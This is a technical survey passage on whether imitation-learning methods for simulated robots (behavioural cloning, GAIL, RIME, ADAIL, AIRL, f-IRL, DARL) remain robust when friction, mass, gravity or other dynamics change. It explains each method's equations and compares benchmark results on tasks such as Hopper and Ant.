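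The closest comparison is between cloned VLAs and VLAs also trained with reinforcement learning. LIBERO-Plus includes one VLA with both kinds of training, RIPT-VLA. Its success rate across all variants was 68.4 per cent, against 69.6 per cent for the cloned OpenVLA-OFT, and the two were within 2.3 points of each other on every kind of change. With a changed starting pose, where reinforcement learning should help most, RIPT-VLA scored 31.2 per cent and OpenVLA-OFT 31.9 per cent.

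This comparison covers only one pair of models, which may differ in more than the reinforcement learning. A fair test would train a copy of one cloned policy further with reinforcement learning in the standard scenes, then evaluate the original and the copy on the same variants with no more training.

Even a clear gain in such a test would be only indirect evidence about adversarial imitation. Reinforcement learning for VLAs usually rewards the robot for completing the task, which the simulator can check, whereas GAIL rewards it for resembling the demonstrations. A robot that picks up the bowl from an angle no demonstrator used gets the full reward for completing the task but may score poorly under GAIL.

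## Can a policy be prepared for friction, mass or gravity it has not met?

The friction and motor changes in MAGICAL were too small to show a difference between BC and GAIL, and picking up a bowl depends little on the physics anyway. Running and hopping depend on it much more. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (Chae, Han and colleagues, 2022) trained GAIL in a simulator with one fixed value of gravity or body mass, then ran the frozen policy at other values. The one-legged Hopper did well only close to the gravity it had trained with, while the four-legged Ant's performance fell more gradually.

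Chae and colleagues plot these scores without listing them, and they don't report results for BC trained in a single world. Their tables compare BC and GAIL after training in several worlds. In one experiment, gravity or mass was set to 50, 100 or 150 per cent of normal, and an expert recorded 50 runs in each world. BC trained on all 150 runs. GAIL used the same recordings and also trained by acting in all three worlds, with one discriminator shared between them. The frozen policies were then tested at 21 values between 50 and 150 per cent.

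| Task and changed quantity | BC, average | BC, lowest | GAIL, average | GAIL, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, gravity | 799 | 448 | 2,905 | 2,290 |
| Walker2d, gravity | 792 | 595 | 4,550 | 2,544 |
| HalfCheetah, gravity | 1,622 | 510 | 4,746 | 4,298 |
| Ant, gravity | 2,189 | 1,129 | 3,882 | 3,432 |
| Hopper, mass | 411 | 163 | 3,100 | 2,526 |
| Walker2d, mass | 705 | 354 | 4,824 | 3,605 |
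| HalfCheetah, mass | 1,047 | −385 | 4,237 | 3,223 |
| Ant, mass | 4,057 | 3,740 | 4,369 | 4,076 |

BC scored far below GAIL in the first seven rows, so those rows are weak evidence of how fast a competent clone would deteriorate. BC came close to the experts, who scored between about 4,140 and 4,400, only on Ant with changed mass. In that row, the only usable one, BC's lowest score was 92 per cent of its average and GAIL's was 93 per cent, which is no real difference. Both methods had also already trained at the two ends of the test range.

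Ho and Ermon's clone nearly matched the Hopper expert with about 1,250 recorded pairs, and BC here had up to 150,000, so a lack of data doesn't explain BC's failure elsewhere. A more likely cause is that the three experts act differently in the same position. Suppose the low-gravity expert pushes off with a command of 0.2 and the high-gravity expert uses 0.8. The policy's input doesn't include gravity, so a clone that averages the two learns 0.5, which may not work well in either gravity. GAIL's policy doesn't receive gravity as an input either, but through practice it can find a gait that works reasonably well in all three settings.

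### Several experts and several worlds

Chae and colleagues' own method, RIME, also trains one policy in several worlds, but changes how it learns from conflicting experts. With N worlds, it uses N² discriminators. D_ij compares the learner's behaviour in world i with the expert from world j, and its output is high for the expert. The policy then minimises

Σ_i E_{ρ_π^i}[ max_j log(1 − D_ij(s,a)) ],

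where ρ_π^i is the learner's occupancy measure in world i. The maximum picks out, for each state and action, the expert that the learner resembles least. If a push-off scores 0.6 against the low-gravity expert and 0.2 against the high-gravity expert, the second comparison supplies the feedback. The policy can't earn a good score by copying the easiest expert and ignoring the others.

Chae and colleagues argue that occupancy matching isn't guaranteed to work across several worlds because a mixture of occupancy measures may not determine the policy. This argument seems mistaken, because the same policy acts in every world, so dividing its combined visits to a state-action pair by its combined visits to the state still gives π(a|s). A simpler objection to matching the experts exactly is that experts in different gravity usually visit different states, and one policy can't reproduce all of their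 occupancy measures at once.

Choosing the expert separately for each action affects performance. Another version in the same study chose the worst-matched expert once per world, using the same recordings, practice and kind of discriminator. When both trained on Hopper at only 50 and 150 per cent gravity, the once-per-world version's lowest score over the range was 1,354, compared with 2,332 for RIME.

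RIME also performed well when gravity and mass changed together. It was trained in the four environments that combine the extreme values of each, then tested on a grid of combinations between them. Its lowest score was 2,431 on Hopper and 3,824 on Walker2d, compared with 712 and 1,245 for GAIL.

The tables list only the average and lowest scores over the whole range, so it is harder to tell how much performance a RIME policy loses in the normal world. On Hopper, RIME trained with three values of gravity averaged 3,164, while the specialised experts in those three worlds scored between 3,620 and 3,818. Some of that shortfall may come from using one gait everywhere, although ordinary imitation error would also contribute. On Ant, RIME showed no visible loss. Between its two training values of gravity, it did better than GAIL policies trained in a single world did at their best.

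The method needs an expert in every sampled environment, but it doesn't always need many recordings from each. Cutting them from 50 runs to 5 left Ant's lowest score under changed gravity about the same, while Hopper's fell from 2,332 to 1,754.

### An adversary with its hand on the controls

Often there is only one simulator, and it is slightly wrong. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification*. The expert's demonstrations come from the real world and record only states. The learner trains in the faulty simulator, then runs in the real world with its policy frozen. In their experiments, the "real world" was the standard version of a simulated task, and the faulty simulator had a different mass or joint friction.

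Their method adds an opponent to the state-only version of GAIL. At each step of practice, the learner's command takes effect with probability α, and the opponent's command replaces it the rest of the time. With α = 0.97, the opponent controls about 30 steps in a run of 1,000. It learns to choose commands that do the most harm, so the learner has to find movements from which it can recover. With D high for the learner, as in Ho and Ermon's convention, the objective is

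min_π max_{π_op} max_D  E_mix[ log D(s,s') ] + E_expert[ log(1 − D(s,s')) ] − λH(π),

where "mix" means that the learner and opponent share control as described. Its turns come at random moments, as motor noise does, but it picks the command that is worst for the robot's current position.

The disturbed commands stand in for unknown physics through a mathematical equivalence. A simulator in which an opponent sometimes takes over behaves exactly like a world with the altered transition law

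T'(s'|s,a) = α T(s'|s,a) + (1 − α) Σ_b π_op(b|s) T(s'|s,b).

A policy that does well against every opponent therefore does well in every world of this form, provided that training finds the true optimum. The guarantee applies only if the real world is one of these worlds.

T' does not cover a robot with twice the mass. In these simulators, the same state and command always lead to the same next state, and T' still gives that state a probability of at least α. The heavier robot ends up in a different state every time. So for the mass and friction tests, the opponent makes training harder, but only experiments can show whether this helps.

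Viano and colleagues set mass in the simulator to between half and twice its real value on five tasks, and did the same with friction on three. Each learner had 10 expert runs and about 3 million steps of practice. They report returns only in plots, averaged over three training runs. Ordinary state-only GAIL did not beat the best robust policy in 36 of the 40 combinations of task and setting, including all those with no mismatch. It did beat it in the other four, which were on Hopper when the simulator's friction was too low and on Swimmer when the simulated mass was too low.

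That count favors the robust method, because its score in each combination is the best obtained from seven values of α. The best value ranged from 0.9 to 0.999, with no clear pattern across tasks, and too strong an opponent made the policy overcautious. Viano and colleagues chose α by trying the finished policies in the real world. This takes far less real-world experience than training there would, but it isn't preparation for an entirely unknown world. They repeated the runs with new random seeds in a separate navigation task, though not for the robots, and found no sign in that task that choosing the best α had inflated the scores.

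The policy performs no worse in the unchanged world, but this also depends on how strong an opponent the designer picks. If the designer had expected a large change and picked a strong opponent, the policy's caution would have made it perform worse when the physics stayed the same. BC isn't part of the comparison because the recordings contain no actions to clone.

### Working out the physics while running

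RIME and the opponent both produce a single way of behaving that has to work under many different dynamics. For some changes, no single way of behaving works. In the lane example, steering left at the edge keeps the driver safe on one road but puts it in the ditch when the steering is reversed. A driver that could tell whether the steering was reversed would be safe on both roads.

*ADAIL* (Lu and Tompson, 2020) gives the policy both the state and a code c that describes the current physics, such as the values of friction and gravity. During training, the simulator draws new values for each run and the policy receives the true c. A second network, Q, learns to estimate c from what happens when the robot acts, and the policy uses this estimate at test time. One step can be enough for the estimate. For example, if a car goes right when commanded to steer left, its steering is reversed.

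The expert's recordings come from only one of the many worlds, which creates a problem for the discriminator. A learner practising on a slope moves differently from an expert on level ground even if it runs well, so the discriminator can recognise the learner by the slope. Lu and Tompson add a second output that tries to predict the physics, and reverse its training signal in the layer it shares with the main output. That layer then tends to lose the features that reveal the physics while keeping those that separate good running from bad. Leaving out this addition, the objective is

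min_π max_{D,Q}  E_expert[ log D(s,a) ] + E_{π(·|c)}[ log(1 − D(s,a)) ] + E[ log Q(c|τ) ],

where τ is the learner's recent experience and D is high for the expert.

CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, provides the clearest test. Lu and Tompson varied the force of each push from −1 to 1, with negative values reversing its direction, and recorded 16 demonstrations at a force of 1. GAIL that had practised over the same range of forces, but without the code, failed when the force was negative. ADAIL did equally well in both directions. When they gave it random codes instead of estimates, it failed throughout the range, so the policy was using the code.

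The ADAIL experiments also varied friction and the horizontal component of gravity for three simulated bodies. For HalfCheetah, the strongest horizontal pull was like running on a slope of about 17 degrees. Under the expert's own physics, ADAIL matched the expert, whereas GAIL with varied practice fell short. Adapting to the physics therefore seems to avoid a loss of performance that varied practice alone can cause when the physics stays the same. The discriminator's extra output helped somewhat even without a code. On Hopper, it raised the average score of GAIL with varied practice from 2,160 to 2,454.

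The gains depend on training in similar physics. Lu and Tompson excluded a block of friction and gravity values from HalfCheetah's training, including those of the expert's environment. In the excluded region, a policy given the true values lost some performance but still mostly worked. Q's estimates got worse there, so the policy that relied on them performed worse too. Training also requires a simulator whose physics the designer can set and label. Lu and Tompson tried a version that learns its own code without labels, but only on HalfCheetah and only with changing friction.

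### One set of recordings and no simulator

BC can't practise in altered worlds, but the way it weighs its recordings can change. Agrawal, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, ask which recorded situations would become more common if the physics changed, and train the clone to be accurate there. Formally, the policy solves

min_π max_{T∈𝒯}  E_{s∼d_T}[ L(π(·|s), π_E(·|s)) ].

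Here L measures the disagreement between clone and expert, 𝒯 is a set of transition laws close to the original one, and d_T is how often the original expert would visit each state under law T. For a given clone, the inner maximisation finds the law in 𝒯 under which the expert would most often visit the states where the clone disagrees with it most.

Suppose the expert driver occasionally slides, so 95 per cent of the recordings show the lane centre and 5 per cent the edge. A clone has an error of 0.01 at the centre and 0.5 at the edge. Its ordinary loss is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.03. If the set of physics allows 30 per cent of all visits to move from the centre to the edge, the worst-case loss is 0.65 × 0.01 + 0.35 × 0.5, or about 0.18. Each edge recording now counts seven times as much, and improving the clone's steering at the edge reduces the worst-case loss far more than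 refining it at the centre.

The clone has no data from the other worlds, so the weights have to come from the original recordings. Agrawal and colleagues achieve this by working with triples of state, action and next state. Each triple gets the weight

w(s,a,s') = d_T(s,a,s') / d_{T₀}(s,a,s'),

where T₀ is the original physics. The balance equation in the title is the bookkeeping rule that every occupancy measure obeys. It excludes impossible weightings, such as one in which the car is often at the edge but never slides there. With this rule and a limit on the total change, the worst weights have a formula that needs only the recorded triples. Training then alternates between updating the terms in that formula and fitting the clone to the reweighted recordings.

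If the expert never slid, reweighting the recordings can't teach the clone what to do at the edge, because there are no examples to weight. The method learns more from the rare corrections that the expert happened to make, so it should benefit from the deliberate disturbances that DART adds to demonstrations. It also aims to copy the expert's original policy. An expert retrained in stronger gravity might walk differently, and the clone couldn't learn how by copying the original more accurately.

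The theory applies only loosely to the experiments. Agrawal and colleagues define "close" by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In a deterministic simulator, even a 1 per cent change in gravity usually changes the next state, which puts the distance at its maximum of 1. The changed worlds in their tests are therefore outside any small set 𝒯. The limit on how much the expert's visits can change is also loose. If transition probabilities can shift by ρ', visits can shift by up to ρ'/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a shift of 0.01 in the transition probabilities raises this limit to 1, which allows any change in visits.

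Even so, the method did well in tests on four simulated bodies. Agrawal and colleagues trained every policy on recordings from the standard simulation, then altered three physical properties of each body, among them gravity, joint stiffness and the range of the motors. Plain BC deteriorated sharply on all four. On Hopper, it couldn't stay upright even after moderate changes, while the reweighted clone's score fell only gradually. On Ant, the reweighted clone kept nearly the same score even when the motors were severely limited.

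An older method, distributionally robust behavioural cloning (DRBC), considers worst-case weights without the balance equation and usually ranked between the two. On HalfCheetah, it held up better than the new method when joint damping or friction increased. Agrawal and colleagues suggest this is because DRBC's settings were tuned separately for each body, while the new method's were tuned once, on Ant. They plot all results as averages over 100 runs and include no GAIL policy.

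### A second controller to absorb the difference

A conventional adaptive controller can help a learned policy handle new physics. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) puts one underneath the policy. The upper layer limits drift caused by the policy's own errors, and the controller compensates when the world behaves differently from the model.

The upper layer uses Taylor Series Imitation Learning (TaSIL), a form of cloning that also matches how the expert's action changes when the state changes slightly. In its simplest version, the loss includes both

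‖π(s) − π_E(s)‖ and ‖∂π/∂s − ∂π_E/∂s‖.

If an expert driver steers with a = −0.5s, where s is the distance from the lane centre, the right command at the centre is 0. A clone that outputs 0 everywhere perfectly fits a recording of driving along the centre, but it never steers back after drifting. TaSIL's second term penalises this clone because its slope is 0 and the expert's is −0.5. A single recorded path usually doesn't reveal these slopes in every direction, so TaSIL needs more than ordinary demonstrations. The slopes have to come from the expert's own controller or from the commands the expert would give in nearby states.

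The lower layer handles a wind that pushes the car sideways by d on each step:

s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t + d.

With a = −0.5s, the car settles at 2d from the centre, or 10 cm for a wind of 5 cm per step. The adaptive controller compares the position the model predicted with the car's actual position, attributes the 5 cm difference to the wind and subtracts it from later commands, so the policy needs no retraining. If the correction were perfect, the car would return to the centre.

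Gahlawat and colleagues describe the real system as

dX = [ f(t,X) + g(t)u + Λ_μ(t,X) ] dt + Λ_σ(t,X) dW,

where u is the sum of the two layers' commands, f and g are the known model, and dW is random disturbance. The unknown terms are Λ_μ, a systematic error in the model, and Λ_σ, the strength of the disturbance. Their aim is a guarantee, available before deployment, that the distribution of the real system's states stays within a certain distance of the intended one. They measure this by the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart two states are. A small change in gravity then counts as small, even without randomness.

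The guarantee can cover only changes that fit the form of the equation. Λ_μ depends on the state but not on the command, so it can represent a change in gravity. Weaker motors or reversed steering would change g, which the design assumes is known. Mass is also a doubtful case, because a heavier body generally responds less to the same command. This kind of robustness comes mainly from engineering knowledge about the system and has little to do with the imitation objective.

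### Stopping when the recordings run out

All these methods try to keep the robot going. Goel and colleagues instead let it stop in states where the recordings don't determine what the expert would do. Even unlimited recordings can't determine this for states they never include.

Selective imitation uses this ambiguity to decide when to stop. Suppose the expert is one of a large but finite set Π of deterministic policies. Training selects a policy to run and some "validators", other policies that also agree with the recordings. In each state, the robot compares the actions these policies give. It continues while they match and stops at the first disagreement. In the lane example, all the policies give the same action at the centre. After a slide, one validator gives left and another right, so the car stops before it can steer into the ditch.

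The amount of data needed grows in proportion to

log|Π| / ε²,

where ε is the error allowed. The logarithm keeps the cost of a large set of policies low. Going from a thousand candidates to a million only doubles the requirement, while halving the permitted error quadruples it. This result is for deterministic policies.

Besides recordings from the original world, the method needs expert trajectories from the test world, although these can consist of states without actions. They show which unfamiliar states a competent driver would reach there, and so where a disagreement between validators matters. Someone therefore has to be able to do the task in the new world before the robot tries it, so the method can't prepare a policy for a change nobody has foreseen.

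The rule can also stop the car very often. On the slippery road, the car slides from the centre with probability 0.1 per step, so the chance of 50 steps without a slide is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. If every slide produces a disagreement, the car stops in more than 99 per cent of runs. Stopping this often may be right for a surgical robot with a surgeon standing by, but a delivery robot would complete very few deliveries. If the new physics reverses the steering in a familiar state, the rule may also fail to stop the car, because all the policies can agree on an action that used to be correct.

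### Does the objective or the extra information do the work?

Chae and colleagues' results allow a rough answer for adversarial imitation, because they trained both GAIL and RIME in two worlds and in three. The third world was the normal one and came with its own expert. The total amount of practice stayed at 10 million steps. The lowest scores between 50 and 150 per cent gravity were:

| Method and training worlds | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
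|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, two | 959 | 1,257 | 2,998 | 2,857 |
| GAIL, three | 2,290 | 2,544 | 4,298 | 3,432 |
| RIME, two | 2,332 | 4,261 | 3,712 | 3,910 |
| RIME, three | 2,316 | 4,821 | 4,599 | 3,485 |

On Hopper, adding a training environment to GAIL helped about as much as switching to RIME's objective. The objective mattered more than the extra environment on Walker2d and Ant, but less on HalfCheetah. Adding a third environment to RIME's two did not change the lowest score on Hopper and reduced it on Ant. How a method combines its experts evidently matters, apart from how many it has.

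But the objective also needed varied practice. Chae and colleagues gave a RIME-like learner recordings from all three worlds but let it practise only in the normal one. It was more robust than standard single-world GAIL, yet its performance still broke down when the physics differed from normal. The expert's low-gravity recordings show a good gait for low gravity, but a learner that practises only in normal gravity never learns what its own movements would do in low gravity.

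BC with reweighted recordings is the clearest case of a better objective helping by itself, because Agrawal and colleagues trained it and plain BC on the same demonstrations and gave neither any practice. Its advantage also suggests that plain BC does not use all the useful information in its data. A similar comparison for adversarial imitation would train GAIL and a robust version in the same simulator, fix the opponent's strength in advance, and test both in physics that were not used to choose that strength.

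## Do rewards learned adversarially carry over to new dynamics?

Methods such as RIME and ADAIL finish training the policy before the dynamics change. Reward re-optimisation instead keeps only the learned reward and trains a new policy on it after the change. The argument for this is that a reward describes the task, while a policy describes one way of doing it. If somebody moves a wall in a maze, reaching the exit is still the right goal, but going left and then straight on may now lead into the wall.

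In theory, GAIL's discriminator can't serve as a reward under new dynamics, because at the optimum it outputs 0.5 for every state-action pair. Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to learn a reward that can be reused there.

### How AIRL extracts a reward

AIRL builds the policy's own action probabilities into the discriminator:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / ( exp f(s,a) + π(a|s) ).

D is high for the expert here, the reverse of Ho and Ermon's convention. Training adjusts only f, because the current policy supplies π. The policy in turn trains on the reward

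log D(s,a) − log(1 − D(s,a)) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s),

in which f does the work of a reward and −log π is a bonus for acting randomly.

When the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator still outputs 0.5 everywhere. But with this formula, D can equal 0.5 only if exp f(s,a) equals the expert's own probability of taking action a, so

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s).

This f varies across actions. If an expert driver turns left at a junction nine times out of ten, f is about −0.1 for left and −2.3 for right. The formula also explains why the expert must act with some randomness, a requirement stated in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, a documentation page for the open-source library imitation. For an action that the expert never takes, f would have to be minus infinity.

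For an expert that maximises reward plus entropy, log π_E(a|s) equals the advantage A*(s,a), which is the total reward from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, minus the value of state s. The advantage is a good reward in the training environment because it is highest for the best action in every state. But the best action depends on which states the actions lead to, so the advantage depends on the training dynamics.

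Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The function g depends only on the current state and is the reward to keep, while h accounts for the rest. In a deterministic world where the true reward r(s) depends only on the state, the advantage is r(s) + γV*(s') − V*(s), where V* is the optimal value of a state. Under the conditions of the theorem below, perfect training then gives g = r and h = V*, each up to a constant.

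The two h terms are an example of potential shaping. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged for any function Φ. Experts with the original and shaped rewards can therefore produce identical demonstrations.

### Two exits that change places

Suppose an agent starts at A. Going left leads to B and from there to the goal G, which pays a reward of 1 and ends the run. Going right leads to a dead end, C. With γ = 0.9, and ignoring the entropy bonus, the values are V(A) = 0.81, V(B) = 0.9, V(C) = 0 and V(G) = 1. The advantages at A are

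left: 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0,
right: 0.9 × 0 − 0.81 = −0.81.

An algorithm that learns an unrestricted f(s,a) assigns these two numbers to "left at A" and "right at A". Every later advantage on either path is 0. Now suppose we swap the exits, so that right leads to B and left leads to the dead end, and train a new policy on the old reward.

| Reward used after the swap | Learned return, left | Learned return, right | Choice | True return |
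|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored advantage, r(s,a) | 0 | −0.81 | Left | 0 |
| Reward on G alone, r(s) | 0 | 0.81 | Right | 0.81 |
| Shaped reward that uses the actual next state | −0.81 | 0 | Right | 0.81 |

The stored advantage sends the agent into the dead end, however long it trains there. The reward on G sends it to the goal.

The last row uses r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), with V taken from the old world. This applies the same shaping as the stored advantage, but uses the state the agent actually reached. In the new world, going right leads to B, so it scores 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, while going left scores −0.81. Along any run, the shaping terms cancel except for the value of the starting state, so every run's total falls by the same 0.81 and the best run stays the best. The harm therefore comes from building the old transitions into r(s,a), not from shaping itself, which is harmless as long as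 it uses the real next state.

Fu and colleagues blur this distinction in their discussion. They call a reward disentangled if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics considered, and they claim in one theorem that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend on the state alone. The theorem is too strong as worded, because the reward in the last row depends on the next state and still works under any dynamics. Their proof relies on a three-state example much like this one, in which the altered reward depends on the state and the action, and the conclusion does hold for rewards of that kind.

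### The conditions on the theorem

The theorem that supports AIRL goes in the other direction, from state-only rewards to disentangled ones. It assumes that the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, that the learned reward produces the right optimal policy in the training environment, and that the training dynamics link all the states. Under these assumptions, the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant and is disentangled with respect to all dynamics. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

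The small world with two exits does not meet this last condition, because no state leads to both B and G in one step, so a reward of 0.9 on B and nothing on G would explain the expert's behavior equally well. That reward still works after the swap at A. But if a later change made B the dead end and let C lead to the goal, the agent would still head for B and earn nothing.

Fu and colleagues note that letting the agent stay where it is can satisfy the condition. In the example, an agent with the wrong reward would then wait at B forever, collecting 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The expert moves on to G, so the demonstrations would rule out the wrong reward.

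The leftover constant can also cause problems when runs end at different times. If it adds 1 to the reward in every state of the example, and the agent can stay in the dead end indefinitely, going to the goal is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52, while the dead end is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The agent prefers the dead end because the run lasts longer there.

*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* deals with this by also learning a reward for the time after a run ends. If that reward contains the same constant, the goal is worth 3.52 + 0.729 × 10 = 10.81, which restores its lead of 0.81.

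A state-only reward can also be too simple for the task. Fu and colleagues compared AIRL's two forms in unchanged environments, with 50 demonstrations. On HalfCheetah, the state-only form scored 892, the state-action form 1,840 and GAIL 1,643. The gap was smaller on Ant, where they scored 1,089, 1,239 and 1,359 in the same order, and on Swimmer all three scored almost the same. The state-only form may have done worse on HalfCheetah because the standard reward there penalizes large motor commands, and a function of the state alone can't express that penalty directly.

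### The maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first checked the theory in small random worlds with 16 states, where they knew the true reward. The state-only form recovered it, while the state-action form learned a shaped version. They then ran two transfer experiments with simulated bodies.

In one experiment, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. It has to go around a wall on the left during training and on the right during the test. In the other, the disabled ant has to run forwards. According to *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, commands to the disabled joints have only about a 150th of their normal effect. The scores are averages over five runs.

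| Reward or policy carried over | Training after the change | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | New policy | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | New policy | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | New policy | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL policy | None | −29.9 | −58.8 |

With the state-only reward, the new policy scored nearly as well in the maze as one trained on the true reward. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its two hind legs, although the healthy ant in the demonstrations only ran sideways. It still scored less than half as much as an ant trained on the true reward.

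The last row doesn't test GAIL's discriminator as a reward, because Fu and colleagues froze GAIL's policy. They didn't train a new policy on the discriminator or retrain GAIL with the old demonstrations after the change. The experiment didn't include BC.

The comparison between AIRL's two forms is fairer, because both had a new policy trained after the change. Policies trained on the entangled state-action reward did about as badly as the frozen GAIL policy in the maze and only slightly better on the ant. In the maze, the old route still earned reward, although the wall now blocked it. AIRL's success therefore depended on a suitable reward as well as on retraining.

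The design of the reward may have helped too. In these experiments, g was a linear function of its inputs and h was a neural network. An ant's state normally includes its speed, so a linear reward for running forwards needs little more than a large weight on that variable. A task whose goal is a complicated function of the state would be a harder test of the method.

Fu and colleagues also tested an older adversarial method, GAN-GCL, which evaluates whole runs instead of single steps. It scored between −40 and −45 on both tasks, whether or not its reward was state-only. These scores don't measure transfer, because the method had already performed poorly on the original tasks.

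### Attempts to build on the ant result

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, learn a state-only reward without a separate shaping network. Their algorithm trains a policy on the current reward, estimates how much more often the expert visits each state than the policy does, and adjusts the reward to reduce the difference. In one version, the gradient of the mismatch L with respect to the reward's parameters is

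∇L = −(1/αT) · Cov( Σ_t ρ_E(s_t)/ρ_π(s_t), Σ_t ∇r(s_t) ),

where ρ_E and ρ_π are the expert's and policy's visit frequencies, α is the weight on entropy, T is the length of a run, and the covariance is taken over the policy's runs. Each step down this gradient raises the reward of states that tend to occur in expert-like runs. A discriminator helps to estimate the ratio ρ_E/ρ_π, but its output is not the final reward.

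Ni and colleagues first checked that their reward could train a new policy in the original environment. With one demonstration, the new policies reached 93 per cent of the expert's score on Hopper, 88 on Walker2d, 102 on HalfCheetah and 82 on Ant. This test is useful before any change of dynamics, because a reward that fails it is unlikely to transfer.

On the disabled ant, f-IRL scored 141.1, and maximum entropy IRL, an older method also given a state-only reward, scored 145.5. Maximum entropy IRL has no discriminator, so adversarial training doesn't seem to be necessary for this kind of transfer. The paper also reports a score of 232.5 for f-IRL, but that is the best single run with up to 50 demonstrations, and it appears beside the other methods' unchanged scores.

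In that comparison, Ni and colleagues took AIRL's score of 130.3 from Fu and colleagues because their own AIRL runs couldn't match it. They also give −29.9 for the frozen GAIL policy on the ant, but that is Fu and colleagues' score for the maze, and the correct figure is −58.8.

The benchmark of 315.5 for the true reward is also low. Fu and colleagues obtained it with TRPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, soft actor-critic (SAC) trained on the true reward averaged 1,089 on the disabled ant over ten runs. Ni and colleagues also used SAC to train policies on their learned reward. If the set-ups are otherwise alike, their score of 141.1 is about 13 per cent of what SAC achieves with the true reward, compared with 45 per cent of the TRPO benchmark. The learned rewards get the ant to move forwards, but apparently not very well.

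*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that its method, which combines AIRL's discriminator with SAC, failed on the same disabled-ant task. The ant never relearned to run, even with a policy built from several smaller networks. In the maze, the agent learned to reach the goal by the new route, but the results varied a great deal between runs. The policy built from smaller networks reduced this variation, as did starting practice from varied positions.

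The failure doesn't prove that the learned reward was wrong, because the method retrained the old policy instead of starting a new one, and a policy that has settled on a four-legged gait may explore too little to discover crawling. The paper suggests another explanation, that the leg sizes in Fu and colleagues' ant happened to suit their method. Training a new policy on the same reward would help distinguish between these explanations.

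Other researchers have had mixed success with AIRL even when the dynamics stay the same. Ni and colleagues' version, which used SAC, reached at most 1 per cent of the expert's score on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant despite extensive tuning, and 19 per cent on HalfCheetah. The version in the software library imitation does much better. The library's *Benchmark Summary* reports average scores over ten runs of 0.98 on Ant, 0.97 on Swimmer, 0.92 on Hopper and 0.63 on HalfCheetah, where 0 is a random agent's score and 1 is the expert's. These scores come from the training environments, so they are evidence that AIRL can imitate an expert, but they don't test its reward under new dynamics.

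SAC may be part of the problem, because it learns from stored experience that includes actions chosen by older policies, while AIRL's formula compares f with the current policy's probabilities. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* found that AIRL's usual training reward worked poorly with SAC on the healthy ant. Training the policy directly on the state-only reward worked much better, although that comparison used a single random seed.

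### Why the last discriminator misleads a beginner

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, argue that built-in dynamics are only part of the problem. The discriminator trains against a policy that keeps improving, so late in training it receives only good imitations and gradually loses its ability to distinguish bad ones. A new policy starts out bad, so it needs the feedback on bad behaviour that the discriminator can no longer provide.

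They demonstrated this on HalfCheetah by saving GAIL's discriminator every five iterations and separately recording a policy as it learned the task from the true reward, from its first clumsy runs to competent ones. The early discriminators classified the clumsy runs as non-expert, but the final ones often didn't, and they gave the clumsy runs higher rewards than the competent ones. In theory the final discriminator should be flat, but in this experiment it would have rewarded an untrained policy for continuing to perform badly.

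Fu and colleagues had noticed the same tendency in AIRL. To reduce forgetting, they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one.

Luo and colleagues' method, DARL, averages the rewards from all the saved discriminators, which number 100 when one is saved every five iterations over 500 iterations. The early discriminators can guide a policy that still performs poorly, and the later ones can refine it once it is competent.

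DARL also tries to remove the dynamics from the reward without giving up its dependence on actions. Two encoders, one for the state and one for the action, compress the discriminator's input into a summary z. Training then adds a penalty to the discriminator's loss:

total loss = discriminator loss + η · I(z; s'),

where I(z; s') is the mutual information between z and the next state, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Since this quantity is hard to compute, a further network tries to predict the next state from z. The encoders learn to make its prediction fit the true next state no better than one picked at random from the data. In the example with two exits, z would hide whether B or C comes next, so the discriminator couldn't reward "left" for its destination.

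Removing all information about the next state from the summary would also remove most of the information about the current state, because a robot's consecutive states are so similar. On HalfCheetah, too large an η did discard information that the reward needed, while with η = 0, the learned reward could train a policy under normal gravity but not under changed gravity.

To test transfer, Luo and colleagues learned each reward under normal gravity, then trained new policies under gravity ranging from about half to nearly twice the normal value. The table gives the share of policy updates during this training for which the learned and true rewards matched on whether the update had improved the policy. VAIL is a variant of GAIL that limits how much information about its input the discriminator can use.

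| Source of the reward | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARL | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| GAIL | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| GAIL, trained on all past runs | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| VAIL | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

AIRL's state-only reward agreed with the true reward only slightly more often than chance, and less often than chance on HalfCheetah. GAIL's discriminator did slightly better than AIRL's reward on all four tasks when the discriminator was trained on all past runs. In this test, training on runs from bad policies seems to have mattered at least as much as the form of the reward.

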